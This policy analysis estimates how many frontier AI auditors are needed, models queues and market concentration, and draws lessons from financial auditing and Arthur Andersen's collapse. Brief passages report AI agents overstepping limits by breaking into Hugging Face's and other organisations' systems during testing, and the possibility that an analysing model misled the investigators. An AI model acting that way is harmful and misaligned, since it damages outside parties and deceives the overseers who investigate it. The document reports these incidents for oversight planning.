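Errors multiply when several inputs are wrong in the same direction. The work would require about six people if five developers each had one 40-week audit, staff spent 80% of their time on audits, and utilisation was 90%. It would require about 400 if twelve developers had 176-week audits and 80-week evaluations, staff spent 40% of their time on audits, and utilisation was 70%. Any single estimate of how many auditors the world needs therefore depends on many assumptions, and the most important is probably what each audit must cover.

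The number of developers is only slightly easier to estimate. METR names five companies with which it has piloted risk assessments: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Putting five into the formula gives 49 staff. Five is probably a low count, because the list includes only companies that agreed to take part, and it doesn't establish which of them a given law covers. The Illinois revenue threshold would probably miss a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which Brundage and colleagues mention as a developer that may not prioritise releasing products. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle as it implements its own frontier AI law.

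The example also assumes that every developer takes the same amount of work to examine, however many the auditor has already examined. But some of the work carries over. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one exercise, with a private report for each company. METR could build a test once and run it on several companies' models. If half of each 40-week evaluation were reusable work like this, and one auditor did all eight evaluations in a round, the example would need 59 staff instead of 79. The saving disappears if eight auditors each build their own tests.

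Permanent teams inside the developers would raise the number again. If each of the eight developers had six full-time embedded assessors, as many as METR has at Anthropic, the total would rise by 48 to 127. If the assessors also kept 40% of their time for other work and had the same slack as everyone else, filling those posts would take 100 people, and the total would be 179.

Not all of this would be extra, however, because a team of six supplies 264 person-weeks a year, more than twice what three risk evaluations take. If the embedded teams also did the evaluations, the requirement would fall to 48 auditors plus the 33 for annual audits. The total of 81 is almost the same as the original 79, and developers would be watched all year. The drawback is that auditors would be evaluating staff they had worked beside for months.

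### Why auditors need spare time

If the pool had exactly enough people for the average year, developers would spend most of that year waiting. The simplest model of a queue shows why. Suppose one team does audits one at a time, requests arrive at random, and the audits vary a lot in length. The standard version of this model assumes that an audit's remaining time doesn't depend on how long it has already taken.

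Let *u* be the team's utilisation and *w* the average wait before an audit starts, measured in average audit lengths. A new request has to wait for every audit ahead of it, and each of them takes one audit length to clear, on average. So *w* equals the average number of audits ahead. Little's law, a general result about queues, says that this number equals the rate at which audits arrive multiplied by the time each one spends waiting and under way. Here that comes to *u* × (*w* + 1). Setting the two equal gives *w* = *u*(*w* + 1), and therefore

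> *w* = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

The average wait is the length of one audit at 50% utilisation, four audits at 80% and nine at 90%. If audits take three months, going from 80% to 90% utilisation lengthens the average wait from one year to more than two. At 100% the queue grows without limit, because the team can never make up the time it loses when requests come slowly.

Several teams that share one queue do much better, because a request waits only if every team is busy, and the next team to finish can take it.

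| Teams sharing one queue | Average wait at 80% | Average wait at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 audit lengths | 9.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The 79 staff in the example, at 60% of their time, amount to about 47 full-time people, or eight teams of six. The average job, counting both audits and evaluations, would take one team about nine weeks. If every team could work for any developer, the average wait at 80% utilisation would be two or three weeks. An 80% target is therefore defensible for a large pool, though it would be far too high for a single team.

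But the eight teams have to be interchangeable. If conflicts of interest left a developer with only two acceptable teams, both as busy as the rest, it would wait about 15 weeks on average for an evaluation to begin. With a new risk evaluation due every 120 days (about 17 weeks), as in the Massachusetts text, the developer would spend most of each interval waiting.

The model overestimates waits for routine audits, which are known about a year ahead and can be scheduled rather than arriving at random. Even without scheduling, the wait for a single team would halve if every audit took the same time. The model fits unplanned work much better, but it underestimates waits when many requests arrive together.

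### Releases and incidents

Brundage and colleagues want different parts of a company checked on different schedules. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so a deep assessment once or twice a year is enough. A new training run, a release or a serious incident should each trigger a review, and automated monitoring should track smaller changes in between. Only the deep assessments can easily be counted as audits per year.

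Developers tend to release models at around the same time as their competitors, which could bunch the reviews together. In the eight-developer example, 79 staff can supply about 40 person-weeks of audit work each week, and average demand is 32. If four developers each needed a 40-person-week evaluation of a new model within the same six weeks, those evaluations would take 27 person-weeks of work each week. The annual audits would take another 13 or 14, using all the capacity. If all eight developers did this, demand would reach 67 person-weeks each week, and meeting it would take about 132 staff. Total demand for the year would not change, so annual figures would still show 20% spare capacity.

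Two of METR's projects overlapped in early 2026. It began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on 11 February, and the assessment window for the four-company exercise opened five days later. The draft review, Anthropic's revised report and METR's updated review all fell within that window.

Assessments are easier to staff when they happen at regular intervals instead of following model releases. METR designed the four-company exercise to repeat at intervals, mainly because a company's internal use of AI creates risks whether or not it releases anything. It tentatively planned another round for late 2026. With a fixed schedule, though, a developer could finish a much stronger model the week after the assessors leave.

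In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public record of what an urgent, unplanned inquiry requires of an auditor's staff. METR and OpenAI agreed on the scope on 29 July, and three investigators started work on OpenAI's premises that evening, two from METR and one on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to stay for two days but spent six there, because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. The report came out on 26 August.

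Six days for three people is less than four person-weeks, far short of an 88-week audit. The figure is low partly because the investigators could read so little of the material themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They gave most of the analysis to other AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages and which METR describes as often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. METR also could not rule out that the model doing the analysis, which was one of the models involved in the attack, had misled the investigators.

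The computing credits were worth about $400,000, far more than the labour. At the example's price for labour, the time on OpenAI's premises was worth about $41,000. Even if all three people had worked on nothing else for the four weeks up to publication, their time would have been worth about $136,000. Converting the total price of an inquiry like this one to person-weeks would therefore suggest a staff several times larger than the one that did the work.

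Auditors are still scarce, even with AI help. METR believes that the inquiry would have been impossible in the time available without AI, but that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes and written a more useful account. AI tools save the most labour on reading and sorting, and the same few experts still have to do the checking. Those experts may have more to check each year, because AI agents are producing the records as well as reading them.

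The inquiry was also narrow, leaving out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether the planned repairs would help. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Three people working for three months would use 39 person-weeks, about as much as one risk evaluation. One such investigation a year would hardly change the total in the example, but six would raise utilisation from 80% to 91%, and the queue would grow much faster than the workload. Singer and colleagues expect AI incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, so a pool of auditors sized for the incidents of 2026 may have too little spare capacity by 2028.

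Incident investigations also depend on particular people. The two METR investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, had also led the four-company assessment that spring, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. If the attack had happened in February, METR would have had to delay the assessment, send less experienced staff to OpenAI, or turn the inquiry down, and its total headcount would have made little difference.

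### Why specialists need their own calculation

The formula treats all person-weeks as interchangeable, but staff with different skills can't replace one another, so the calculation has to be done separately for each skill. The skill that runs out first then limits how many audits the pool can finish.

Suppose 26 of the 208 person-weeks of work each developer needs a year are for biosecurity. The eight developers together then need 208 person-weeks of biosecurity work, which takes ten specialists by the same formula. If the pool of 79 includes only four biosecurity specialists, they can supply about 106 person-weeks with no slack, enough for four developers. The other four developers would get audits that leave out biosecurity, or no audits, while other staff had time to spare.

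Jobs also wait longer when fewer specialists can do them. If eight interchangeable teams are each busy 80% of the time, the average wait is 0.3 times the length of an average job. If a lone specialist is that busy, the average wait is four times the length of an average job. To match the eight teams, the specialist could be busy only about 22% of the time. Funders will think it wasteful for an auditor to pay someone who is free for most of the year, so the auditor will be tempted to fill that time with other work and let audits wait.

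Subcontracting can help, because five biosecurity experts who serve every lead auditor will get through more work than five who each serve one. Cross-training would also help, at least between neighbouring subjects. How much either can help depends on how narrow the jobs are. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role at the developer. If he is right, the number of auditors has to be calculated separately for dozens of roles, and 79 well-chosen people might still be too few.

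## Concentration: how the work is divided among auditors

Concentration is the degree to which a few auditors do most of the work. This problem and a shortage of audit staff can each exist without the other. Seventy-nine audit staff supply the same number of person-weeks whether they all work for one auditor or are spread across twenty.

In the example with eight developers, demand was 1,664 person-weeks a year and each staff member could supply 26.4. One auditor with 160 staff could do all of the work at about 39% utilisation. Waits would be short, but every developer would depend on the same organisation. If there were instead ten auditors with four staff each, none would dominate, but demand would be 158% of capacity, and no single auditor could supply the eight people assumed for an AAL-2 audit.

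A shortage can even reduce concentration. This happened in the United States after 2002, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008). New rules had added to the work in each company audit, and the four largest accounting firms were short of staff. They resigned from some smaller clients and quoted others fees they would not pay. By 2006 the four firms' share of the smallest public companies had fallen from 44% to 22%. If METR were too busy for smaller developers, and those developers hired less experienced auditors, frontier AI audits would also become less concentrated, but the pool of auditors would be no better.

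### Measuring it

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of the work done by the four largest firms. It is easy to collect, but it doesn't show how those four divide the work. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) accounts for this by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results.

> Four equal firms: 25² + 25² + 25² + 25² = 2,500
>
> Shares of 50, 20, 20 and 10: 2,500 + 400 + 400 + 100 = 3,400

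The four-firm share is 100% in both cases. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For the second market that number is 2.9, so the market, with four auditors, is about as concentrated as one with three equal-sized auditors.

Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800, and a merger is presumed harmful if it leaves the index above that threshold and raises it by more than 100 points. Five equal firms score 2,000, so a market needs at least six firms to stay below the threshold. The 2010 guidelines set the threshold at 2,500, which four equal firms would not exceed. Both thresholds are rules of thumb for judging whether merging firms could raise prices or otherwise weaken competition, and were not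 meant to estimate how many auditors a safety law needs.

The result also depends on what the shares measure, such as audits or fees. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates UK auditors, covers public-interest entities (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers) in its *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025). In 2024, firms outside the four largest did 40% of these audits but earned about 9% of the fees.

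An index based on fees would make little sense for frontier AI at present, because METR takes no money from frontier developers and would have a share of zero. Person-weeks would be a better basis, but auditors don't publish them. An index can instead be based on the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have named. There are seven pairings of a developer with an evaluator, two involving METR and one for each of five other organisations. The index comes to 1,837, barely above the 2023 line. This makes the market look more competitive than it is, since a biosecurity specialist such as SecureBio could not easily replace an interpretability lab such as Goodfire. Separate indices for each speciality would be much higher.

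### When only one auditor is left

Suppose four equal auditors serve the whole market. Developer A pays one of them to advise on its safety plans, a second has a director who recently worked at Developer A, and a third has no free staff until autumn. The market-wide index is still 2,500, but Developer A has only one auditor to choose from, so the index for its own options is 10,000.

GAO's *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) describes a similar hypothetical. A multinational oil company uses one of the four largest accounting firms as its auditor and another for its internal audits. It wants to change auditors and believes that only these four firms are big enough to audit it. Independence rules exclude the firm doing the internal audits, and one of the remaining two doesn't bid because it serves only small companies in that industry. That leaves one candidate, which probably knows it has no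 competition.

Real industries also differed a lot from the average. In 2006, the index was 2,300 for all US public-company audits but over 3,500 for utilities. In agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, one firm had 77% of the market and another of the four had 1%. The 77% share alone contributed 5,929 points to that industry's index.

Clients can partly protect their own choice of auditor. In GAO's 2008 survey, 96% of large companies bought some non-audit services from at least one of the four largest firms. A few told GAO that they deliberately kept one of the four free of any work that would disqualify it as an auditor. An AI developer could do the same by taking its safety advice from firms it would never want as auditors. Conflicts that arise when staff change jobs are harder to prevent, because the developer doesn't control whom an auditor hires.

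The public benefits in one way when a developer has only one possible auditor. The developer cannot go elsewhere, so it has less power to demand a lenient report. But it might miss its legal deadline if that auditor is busy.

### Evidence from company audits

The case against concentration is that it leaves clients with too little choice, raises fees, makes auditors dependent on their largest clients and slows innovation. Financial auditing is a useful test of these claims because the law requires public companies to buy audits of their own accounts, and four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have dominated the market since Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002.

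There is strong evidence that large companies have little choice of auditor. For its 2003 study, GAO sampled 250 of the Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue, and reported on the 148 that had responded by then. Of those that answered the question, 94% said they would have three or fewer alternatives if they changed auditor, and 88% said they wouldn't consider a firm outside the largest four. For its 2008 study, GAO sampled 595 companies of all sizes and received 406 usable responses. Of the large companies, 82% said they had three or fewer choices and 57% said this was not enough, up from 43% in the earlier survey. The margin of error in 2008 was as much as 12 percentage points, so the size of the increase is uncertain. About three-quarters of the smallest companies were satisfied with the number of choices they had.

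Large companies' behaviour matched their answers. Between January 2003 and June 2007, 95 of them left one of the four largest firms, and 88 of these went to another of the four. The pattern was the same in the UK in 2024, when the FRC counted 29 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, that changed auditor. All 29 moved from one of the four to another. The four did 87% of FTSE 350 audits that year and earned 98% of the fees. Hood (2026), in *Audit*, reported that the four still collect most audit fees in the US.

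Hundreds of US accounting firms audit public companies, so the number of firms was not the constraint. In 2008, 92% of the large companies unwilling to use a smaller firm said an important reason was that it couldn't handle their size and complexity. Over 70% of the smaller firms didn't want more large clients, partly because a lawsuit over one failed client could ruin them. Frontier AI auditing could develop the same way, with dozens of small evaluators but only two or three organisations able to lead an AAL-2 audit.

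### Fees and quality

There is much less evidence that concentration raised fees. The four largest firms' clients accounted for 63% of US public companies' sales in 1988 and 71% in 1997. Research that GAO reviewed in 2003 found that audit fees, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat or fell slightly from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. GAO also built a model in which clients chose auditors purely on price. The model predicted that the four largest firms would audit 64% of the companies in its sample, and the actual figure was 62%. Price competition could therefore produce a market this concentrated, but other forces could too.

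Audit fees had risen sharply by 2008, and GAO tried to separate the causes. It compared fees at more than 12,000 companies across industries and years from 2000 to 2006, accounting for each company's size and other characteristics. In general, companies in industries with more concentrated audit markets did not pay more, but the largest companies paid about 0.5% more when their industry's concentration index was 10% above average. By comparison, a new requirement to audit internal controls raised fees by about 45%.

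GAO cautioned that its results did not prove that fees were competitive. Its comparison between industries would also mostly miss price increases if the loss of Arthur Andersen let the remaining firms raise prices in every industry at once. GAO cited a 2004 study by Asthana and colleagues that attributed a rise in the largest firms' price premium to reduced competition, although critics said the study couldn't account for earlier trends.

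Higher fees would matter less in frontier AI than in most markets. Even for a developer at the Illinois law's threshold of $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of revenue. Waiting six months for an auditor could be much worse for a developer than paying twice the price.

GAO also did not find that concentration had lowered audit quality. Most of the people it interviewed in 2007 who discussed quality thought it had improved, and some credited the 2002 reforms. A few academics and others told GAO that having only four firms was harming quality. But quality is hard to measure, and GAO's company survey went to the chairs of audit committees, the board members who hire the auditor. They can judge whether an auditor is responsive, but may not know what it missed. Spreading the work more widely has risks too, since FRC still finds a gap in quality between the largest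 UK firms and the rest.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was more worried. Its *Statutory audit services market study* (2019) examined why British audits had fallen short. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the CMA considered the market fragile, hard to enter, and lacking in choice and resilience. In *CMA's final report for statutory audit market study*, its chairman, Tyrie (2019), recommended compulsory joint audits, in which two firms share responsibility for one client. He expected smaller firms to gain capacity, which would widen choice and so improve quality. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy recorded that the CMA also wanted regulators to supervise audit committees and the largest firms to separate their audit practices from their other work.

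GAO concluded in 2008 that nothing required immediate action, because it had seen little harm and knew of no remedy without serious drawbacks. The CMA gave more weight to the market's fragility, which fees cannot measure. Its plan for joint audits might have tested whether spreading the work improves quality. But AB magazine, a publication for accountants, reported in February 2026 that the government had shelved its audit reforms.

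### Dependence and innovation

Concentration among auditors may make each of them less dependent on any one client. In 2006 each of the four largest US firms had more than 1,000 public-company clients, so an average client provided less than 0.1% of a firm's income. Some academics told GAO that size might help these firms resist pressure from large clients to lower their standards. If the same clients were divided among many more auditors, each auditor would have more to lose from offending one of them. This effect is small in a market with thousands of clients but serious in a market with eight.

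GAO noted that dominant firms may feel little pressure to offer new services, but also that competition between a few large firms can be intense. It did not measure whether concentration slowed innovation. Spreading the work among more auditors duplicates effort if each builds its own tests. They could avoid some of this duplication by sharing software, as METR does.

### A limit on fees, with too few clients

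Independence rules could push frontier AI auditing towards concentration. In other kinds of auditing, the benchmark for depending too much on one client is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, according to Brundage and colleagues.

A firm that did only frontier audits would need at least seven equal clients to keep each within a 15% limit, because 100 ÷ 15 is 6.7, and at least ten to keep each within a 10% limit. If there are eight developers and each has one lead auditor, only one such firm could exist under the 15% limit. It would be lead auditor for at least seven of the eight, and the market index would be at least 7,800. No such firm could exist under the 10% limit.

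The clients would also have to pay almost equal fees. With seven clients, the largest could pay only about 6% more than each of the others before its share of the fees passed 15%. A developer with dozens of models would probably cost much more to audit than one with a few.

The table below assumes equal fees and one lead auditor for each of the eight developers.

| Limit on one client's share | Clients a frontier-only firm needs | Frontier-only firms possible | Income a firm with two frontier clients needs from elsewhere |
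|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 80% |
| 15% | 7 | 1 | 70% |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| 25% | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 0% |

More firms could fit under a 15% limit if each developer hired several auditors, which the Massachusetts Senate's text would allow for risk evaluations. If each of the eight developers gave equal amounts of work to three firms, three firms could have eight clients each, and every client would provide 12.5% of a firm's income. But each firm would then know every developer's secrets. If a firm lost two clients because of conflicts of interest, the other six would each provide 16.7% of its income, which is over the limit.

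Much would depend on whether the attorney general read the same text's ban on financial dependence as a limit of 15% of income or as something looser.

### A higher limit

Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit because it has so few potential clients, but they don't propose a number. With a limit of 25%, two specialist auditors could divide the eight developers between them, but each could then lose a quarter of its income by upsetting one client. An auditor with 40 staff might have to dismiss ten, and its managers would know this when deciding how to word a damaging finding.

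A new auditor has an even harder problem, since its first client provides all its income. A strict limit from the first day would therefore keep out any newcomer with no other business. A regulator could give new auditors two or three years to meet the limit, and require them to publish how much of their income comes from each developer in the meantime. This would leave some auditors too dependent on one client for a while, but it seems better than permanently protecting the firm that entered the market first.

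### Other business

Brundage and colleagues also mention that an auditor could stay under the limit by working for companies outside frontier AI or doing other kinds of work. The largest accounting firms stay under it this way. Judging by the FRC's totals, the ten largest audit fees in the FTSE 350 averaged about £42 million in 2024. If the four largest firms had done nothing but FTSE 350 audits, they would have earned about £336 million each on average, and a client paying £42 million would have provided almost 13% of that. The actual share is much smaller because the firms have many other clients and provide other services.

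A frontier auditor would need a lot of other business. At the labour costs used earlier, each developer in the example would spend about $2.4 million a year on audits and evaluations. An auditor with two such clients would earn $4.7 million and need another $11 million from elsewhere to meet a 15% limit. Four such auditors would together need about $44 million of other work, more than twice the $19 million that all eight developers would spend.

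A security or accounting firm could already have that much other work, whereas a nonprofit evaluator would have to build it from nothing. Checking a bank's chatbot might bring in money, but it might not teach the staff much about frontier models and could keep them busy when a developer needed them.

Consulting would create new conflicts of interest. US Justice Department officials told GAO that the 2002 restrictions on non-audit services had made accounting firms less likely to sell audits cheaply to win other work from the same client. An AI auditor might sell audits cheaply to win work as a security adviser, and would then have a reason not to offend the client even if the audit brought in only 5% of its income. A limit on fees should therefore count everything the developer and its affiliates pay the auditor, including consulting fees.

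### Payment by someone else

The direct solution is for someone other than the developer to pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want urgent research into such arrangements, with progress by the end of 2026, because letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that a public body uses to pay the auditors. For the eight developers in the example, the levy would need to raise about $19 million a year. An auditor could then specialise in frontier AI and have only one or two assignments without taking fees from the companies it audits.

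The auditor would still depend on whoever ran the fund, and that body would need its own protection from the industry and from politicians. The way auditors are chosen would also have to change, because if the developer could still replace its auditor every year, an auditor that wanted to keep the job would have much the same reason to be lenient, whoever paid it.

A limit on fees would also miss other kinds of dependence. METR would pass even a 10% limit, but it has accepted computing credits from OpenAI, and its work inside Anthropic and OpenAI depends on both companies continuing to let it in.

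## Single points of failure

If Anthropic or OpenAI denied METR access, the damage would depend on whether anyone else could take over its work. If nobody could do so in time, METR would be a single point of failure. A lone specialist or a shared resource can also be one.

A concentration index doesn't show whether a market has a single point of failure. Twenty auditors of equal size score only 500, far below the 1,800 above which US regulators call a market highly concentrated. But if all twenty send their biological-weapons work to the same specialist, that person's resignation could delay every audit. Two equal auditors score 5,000, but either could do all the work if both were normally busy less than half the time.

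### Ways to lose an auditor

An auditor can stop auditing one developer or all of them, and its staff may or may not be able to continue the work elsewhere.

| Cause | Who loses the auditor | Could its staff continue elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Every client | Yes, if another auditor hires them |
| Loss of licence or accreditation | Every client | Usually, unless the ban names them |
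| Security breach | Probably every client, until the auditor fixes it | Only once developers trust them again |
| Conflict of interest | One developer | Not for that developer, if the conflict is personal |
| Withdrawn access | One developer | Perhaps not, if the developer objects to the people |
| Political exclusion | Every client in that country | Depends on whether officials object to the organisation or its staff |
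| Departure of key staff | Any developer that needs their skill | Not if they join a developer |

Some of these causes reinforce each other. In *Too Big to Fail*, Cunningham (2006) describes the bankruptcy of Laventhol & Horwath, an American accounting firm just below the largest in size. A series of damages awards, including one of $73 million, weakened the firm, and the bad publicity then made it almost impossible to find new clients. A nonprofit evaluator with a few dozen staff could fail over a much smaller sum.

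METR has not been excluded for political reasons, but it is easy to imagine how it could be. Curi found that some White House officials already distrust the existing evaluators. If a federal law let those officials approve auditors, METR could lose all its work under that law without having made a mistake.

### Shared suppliers

Auditors and developers can also depend on the same supplier. Irregular, a security-testing company, builds simulated computer networks in which AI models try to find hidden information by hacking. In 2026 a configuration error left some of these networks connected to the internet, and models that had been told they were offline broke into real organisations' systems.

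Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day after finding suspicious records. Six runs had reached three outside organisations. On 29 July, OpenAI learned from Irregular that its models had done something similar, and Irregular paused those evaluations too (OpenAI, 2026). Meta's models had also broken into another organisation's systems during testing with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

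One supplier's mistake interrupted testing at two competing developers and affected a third. The interruption may have been short, since OpenAI reported on 4 August that Irregular had fixed the known problems. The incidents also created more work for METR. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR by 30 July, the day after METR's investigators started work on the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI.

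A shared funder would be harder to notice, because a list of auditors would still show separate organisations. If one foundation paid for four nonprofit auditors and then changed its priorities, all four might close in the same year. Auditors can also fail without closing, if they share an error of judgement and all reach the same wrong conclusion.

### The one-firm-loss test

Electricity grid planners follow a rule, usually called N−1, that the grid must keep working if any one component fails, even its largest power station. A pool of auditors passes the equivalent one-firm-loss test if the remaining firms could still do every required audit after any one firm left.

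Suppose there are *n* equal, interchangeable firms, each able to do one unit of work a year. At utilisation *u*, they have *n* × *u* units of work between them. After one firm leaves, the others can do *n* − 1 units. They can absorb the work only if *n* − 1 is at least *n* × *u*, which rearranges to

> *n* ≥ 1 ÷ (1 − *u*)

At 80% utilisation, the pool needs at least five firms. But with exactly five, the four survivors would have no free time, so their queue would keep growing. A stricter test requires the survivors to stay at or below 90% utilisation, so *n* must be at least 0.9 ÷ (0.9 − *u*).

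| Utilisation before the loss | Firms needed if survivors can be completely full | Firms needed if survivors stay at or below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 3 |
| 60% | 3 | 3 |
| 70% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% | 5 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | No number is enough |

In the earlier example, eight developers needed 79 audit staff at 80% utilisation, or 63 with every available hour filled. If four equal firms employ the 79 and one closes, 59 are left. Even with every available hour filled, they fall about 100 person-weeks short, slightly more than the work of one annual audit.

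Unequal firms make this much worse. At utilisation *u*, no auditor may hold more than 1 − *u* of the pool's capacity, which is 20% at 80% utilisation. Suppose one firm has 40 of the 79 staff and three have 13 each. The pool can lose any one of the small firms and still have 66 people. If it loses the large one, the remaining 39 people fall 634 person-weeks short, about what three developers need in a year.

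Conflicts of interest can cause a shortage of auditors even when the remaining firms have enough staff in total. If a pool of five 16-person firms loses one, 64 people remain for work that needs 63. But if two of the four remaining firms have conflicts with the developer that lost its auditor, the other two can take it on only by dropping existing clients, who then have to change auditors too.

A new auditor must also learn how the company works. If that adds 20% to the work the auditor takes over in the first year, the shortage in the four-firm example grows from 100 person-weeks to 183. The delay could matter more than the extra work. If the handover took 13 of the 17 weeks between risk evaluations under the Massachusetts text, a 40-person-week evaluation would need ten people for the remaining four weeks.

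The test is too pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes that the lost firm's staff are no longer available. In the four-firm example, the remaining firms would have enough people if they hired four of the 20 who had lost their jobs.

### Arthur Andersen

This is roughly what happened when Arthur Andersen collapsed. In 2001 it was the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States, with worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion. In March 2002 a federal grand jury indicted it for destroying evidence about Enron, an energy company it had audited that had failed the year before. At the time, according to GAO, Andersen audited about 2,400 US public companies. A jury convicted the firm on 15 June, and it stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

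Few clients left Andersen before its indictment, even though it had disclosed in January that it had shredded documents. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) followed 407 clients that ended up with one of the four remaining large firms. Five had left by the indictment, another 282 left in the three months before the conviction, and the last 120 had gone by 2 August. *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?* (Barton, 2005) also found that about 95% of clients in its sample stayed until after the indictment. A frontier AI auditor in trouble might likewise keep most of its clients until they all needed a replacement at once.

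GAO traced 1,085 clients that changed auditor between October 2001 and December 2002. The four largest firms took 938 of them, and 52 smaller firms shared the other 147. Only one of the 86 companies with assets above $5 billion chose a smaller firm, compared with 29% of those with assets below $100 million.

The four remaining firms could absorb so many clients partly because they also took over Andersen's offices. Blouin and colleagues classified 226 of their 407 companies as having followed their old audit team to its new employer. Casella Waste Systems hired KPMG in May because it expected Andersen's Boston team to move there. The team joined PricewaterhouseCoopers instead, and three weeks later Casella dropped KPMG to follow it. The study left out clients of the New York, Houston and Chicago offices, whose staff often scattered among several firms, so the true proportion may differ. In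 the UK, Deloitte took over Andersen's practice and kept 74% of Andersen's clients, according to Abidin (2006).

The costs are harder to establish. *Vanderbilt study ties public perception of auditor reputation to companies' market value* (2002) reports that the market value of 284 large Andersen clients fell 2% in the three days after the shredding became public. Clients of the Houston office that had audited Enron lost 4%. Those losses came from doubts about Andersen's past audits, well before the clients had to find a new auditor.

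Higher fees are a more direct cost of having fewer firms. Joseph Gerakos and Chad Syverson of the University of Chicago estimated that fees in an industry rose by 0.15% for each percentage point of its assets that Andersen had audited (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). An industry where Andersen had a 20% share would therefore have paid 3% more, and the effect lasted until at least 2010. Srinidhi, Hossain and Lim, in *The effect of Arthur Andersen's demise on clients' audit fees*, found that former Andersen clients in 12 other countries paid more than comparable companies. In the UK, however, Abidin found that former Andersen clients' fees rose by less than the market's.

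Gerakos and Syverson also estimated that if one of the Big Four exited, its US clients would lose $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year in value because they could no longer hire their preferred auditor. Higher fees would cost companies another $300 million to $500 million. No new rival of similar size had emerged since Andersen's exit.

Studies of audit quality have reached different conclusions. Blouin and colleagues measured how far companies' reported profits depended on their managers' accounting judgements. Among companies whose profits had depended most on those judgements, those that chose an entirely new auditor showed no significant improvement, while those that followed their Andersen team became less aggressive in their accounting. Srinidhi and colleagues found better accounts among former Andersen clients outside the US. Neither result suggests that being forced to change auditor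 did the companies lasting harm.

Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015), in *Consequences of Audit Office Reputation Shocks*, found that when an audit office gains a major client, it runs short of capacity and the quality of its other clients' accounts in the same industry falls for a while. If one of five frontier AI auditors closed and left the other four working at full capacity, they could easily have the same problem.

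Frontier AI is also less able to replace a failed auditor than accounting was when Andersen collapsed. Each of the four surviving firms had more than 12,000 partners and professional staff in the US and followed the same accounting standards as Andersen. METR has a few dozen staff, and every evaluator has its own methods. If METR closed, the developers could outbid other auditors for its researchers, and few of those who joined a developer would then be independent enough to return to auditing.

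### Too few to fail

A regulator may hesitate to punish an auditor that the market can't replace. The usual example is KPMG, which admitted in 2005 to helping wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in taxes through a scheme that produced more than $11 billion in false tax losses and at least $115 million in fees over six years. The Justice Department charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to defer prosecution if the firm paid $456 million, cooperated with investigators and set up an ethics programme. Prosecutors later dropped the charge because KPMG had complied, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

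In *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, Gonzales (2005) explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy, but he did not mention the number of accounting firms. Two tax lawyers, Michel and Thorn, thought the prospect of having only three large firms left was undoubtedly a main reason for the deal. William McDonough, the departing chairman of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates US auditors, was worried about losing one of the big four. In *PCAOB voices concern on 'big four' collapse*, he says of such a failure, "None of us has a clue what to do." ProMarket later wrote that regulators give the largest firms a "too few to fail" pass.

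Cunningham worries that firms will have less reason to be careful if they conclude that the government will never let one of them collapse. American Antitrust Institute (2011) said regulators were generally reluctant to take drastic action for fear of losing another firm.

Authorities have still imposed substantial penalties on large audit firms. The $456 million was about 14% of KPMG's US revenue in 2002, and the government also prosecuted nine individuals. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission barred Ernst & Young from taking new audit clients for six months because it had broken independence rules. CFO, a business magazine, noted that this left some companies with only one alternative if they wanted to change auditor. Japan's regulator went further in 2006, suspending ChuoAoyama, one of the country's largest audit firms, for two months over its part in an accounting fraud. Skinner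 and Srinivasan report in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* that about a quarter of the firm's clients left.

Regulators punished large auditors in these cases, usually in ways they expected the firm to survive, so large auditors don't seem to be generally immune from punishment. The KPMG case fits well with the narrower claim that regulators avoid penalties likely to destroy the firm. But we can't tell from one decision how much the number of firms mattered, because KPMG had also cooperated and the Justice Department considers harm to bystanders in cases from other industries too.

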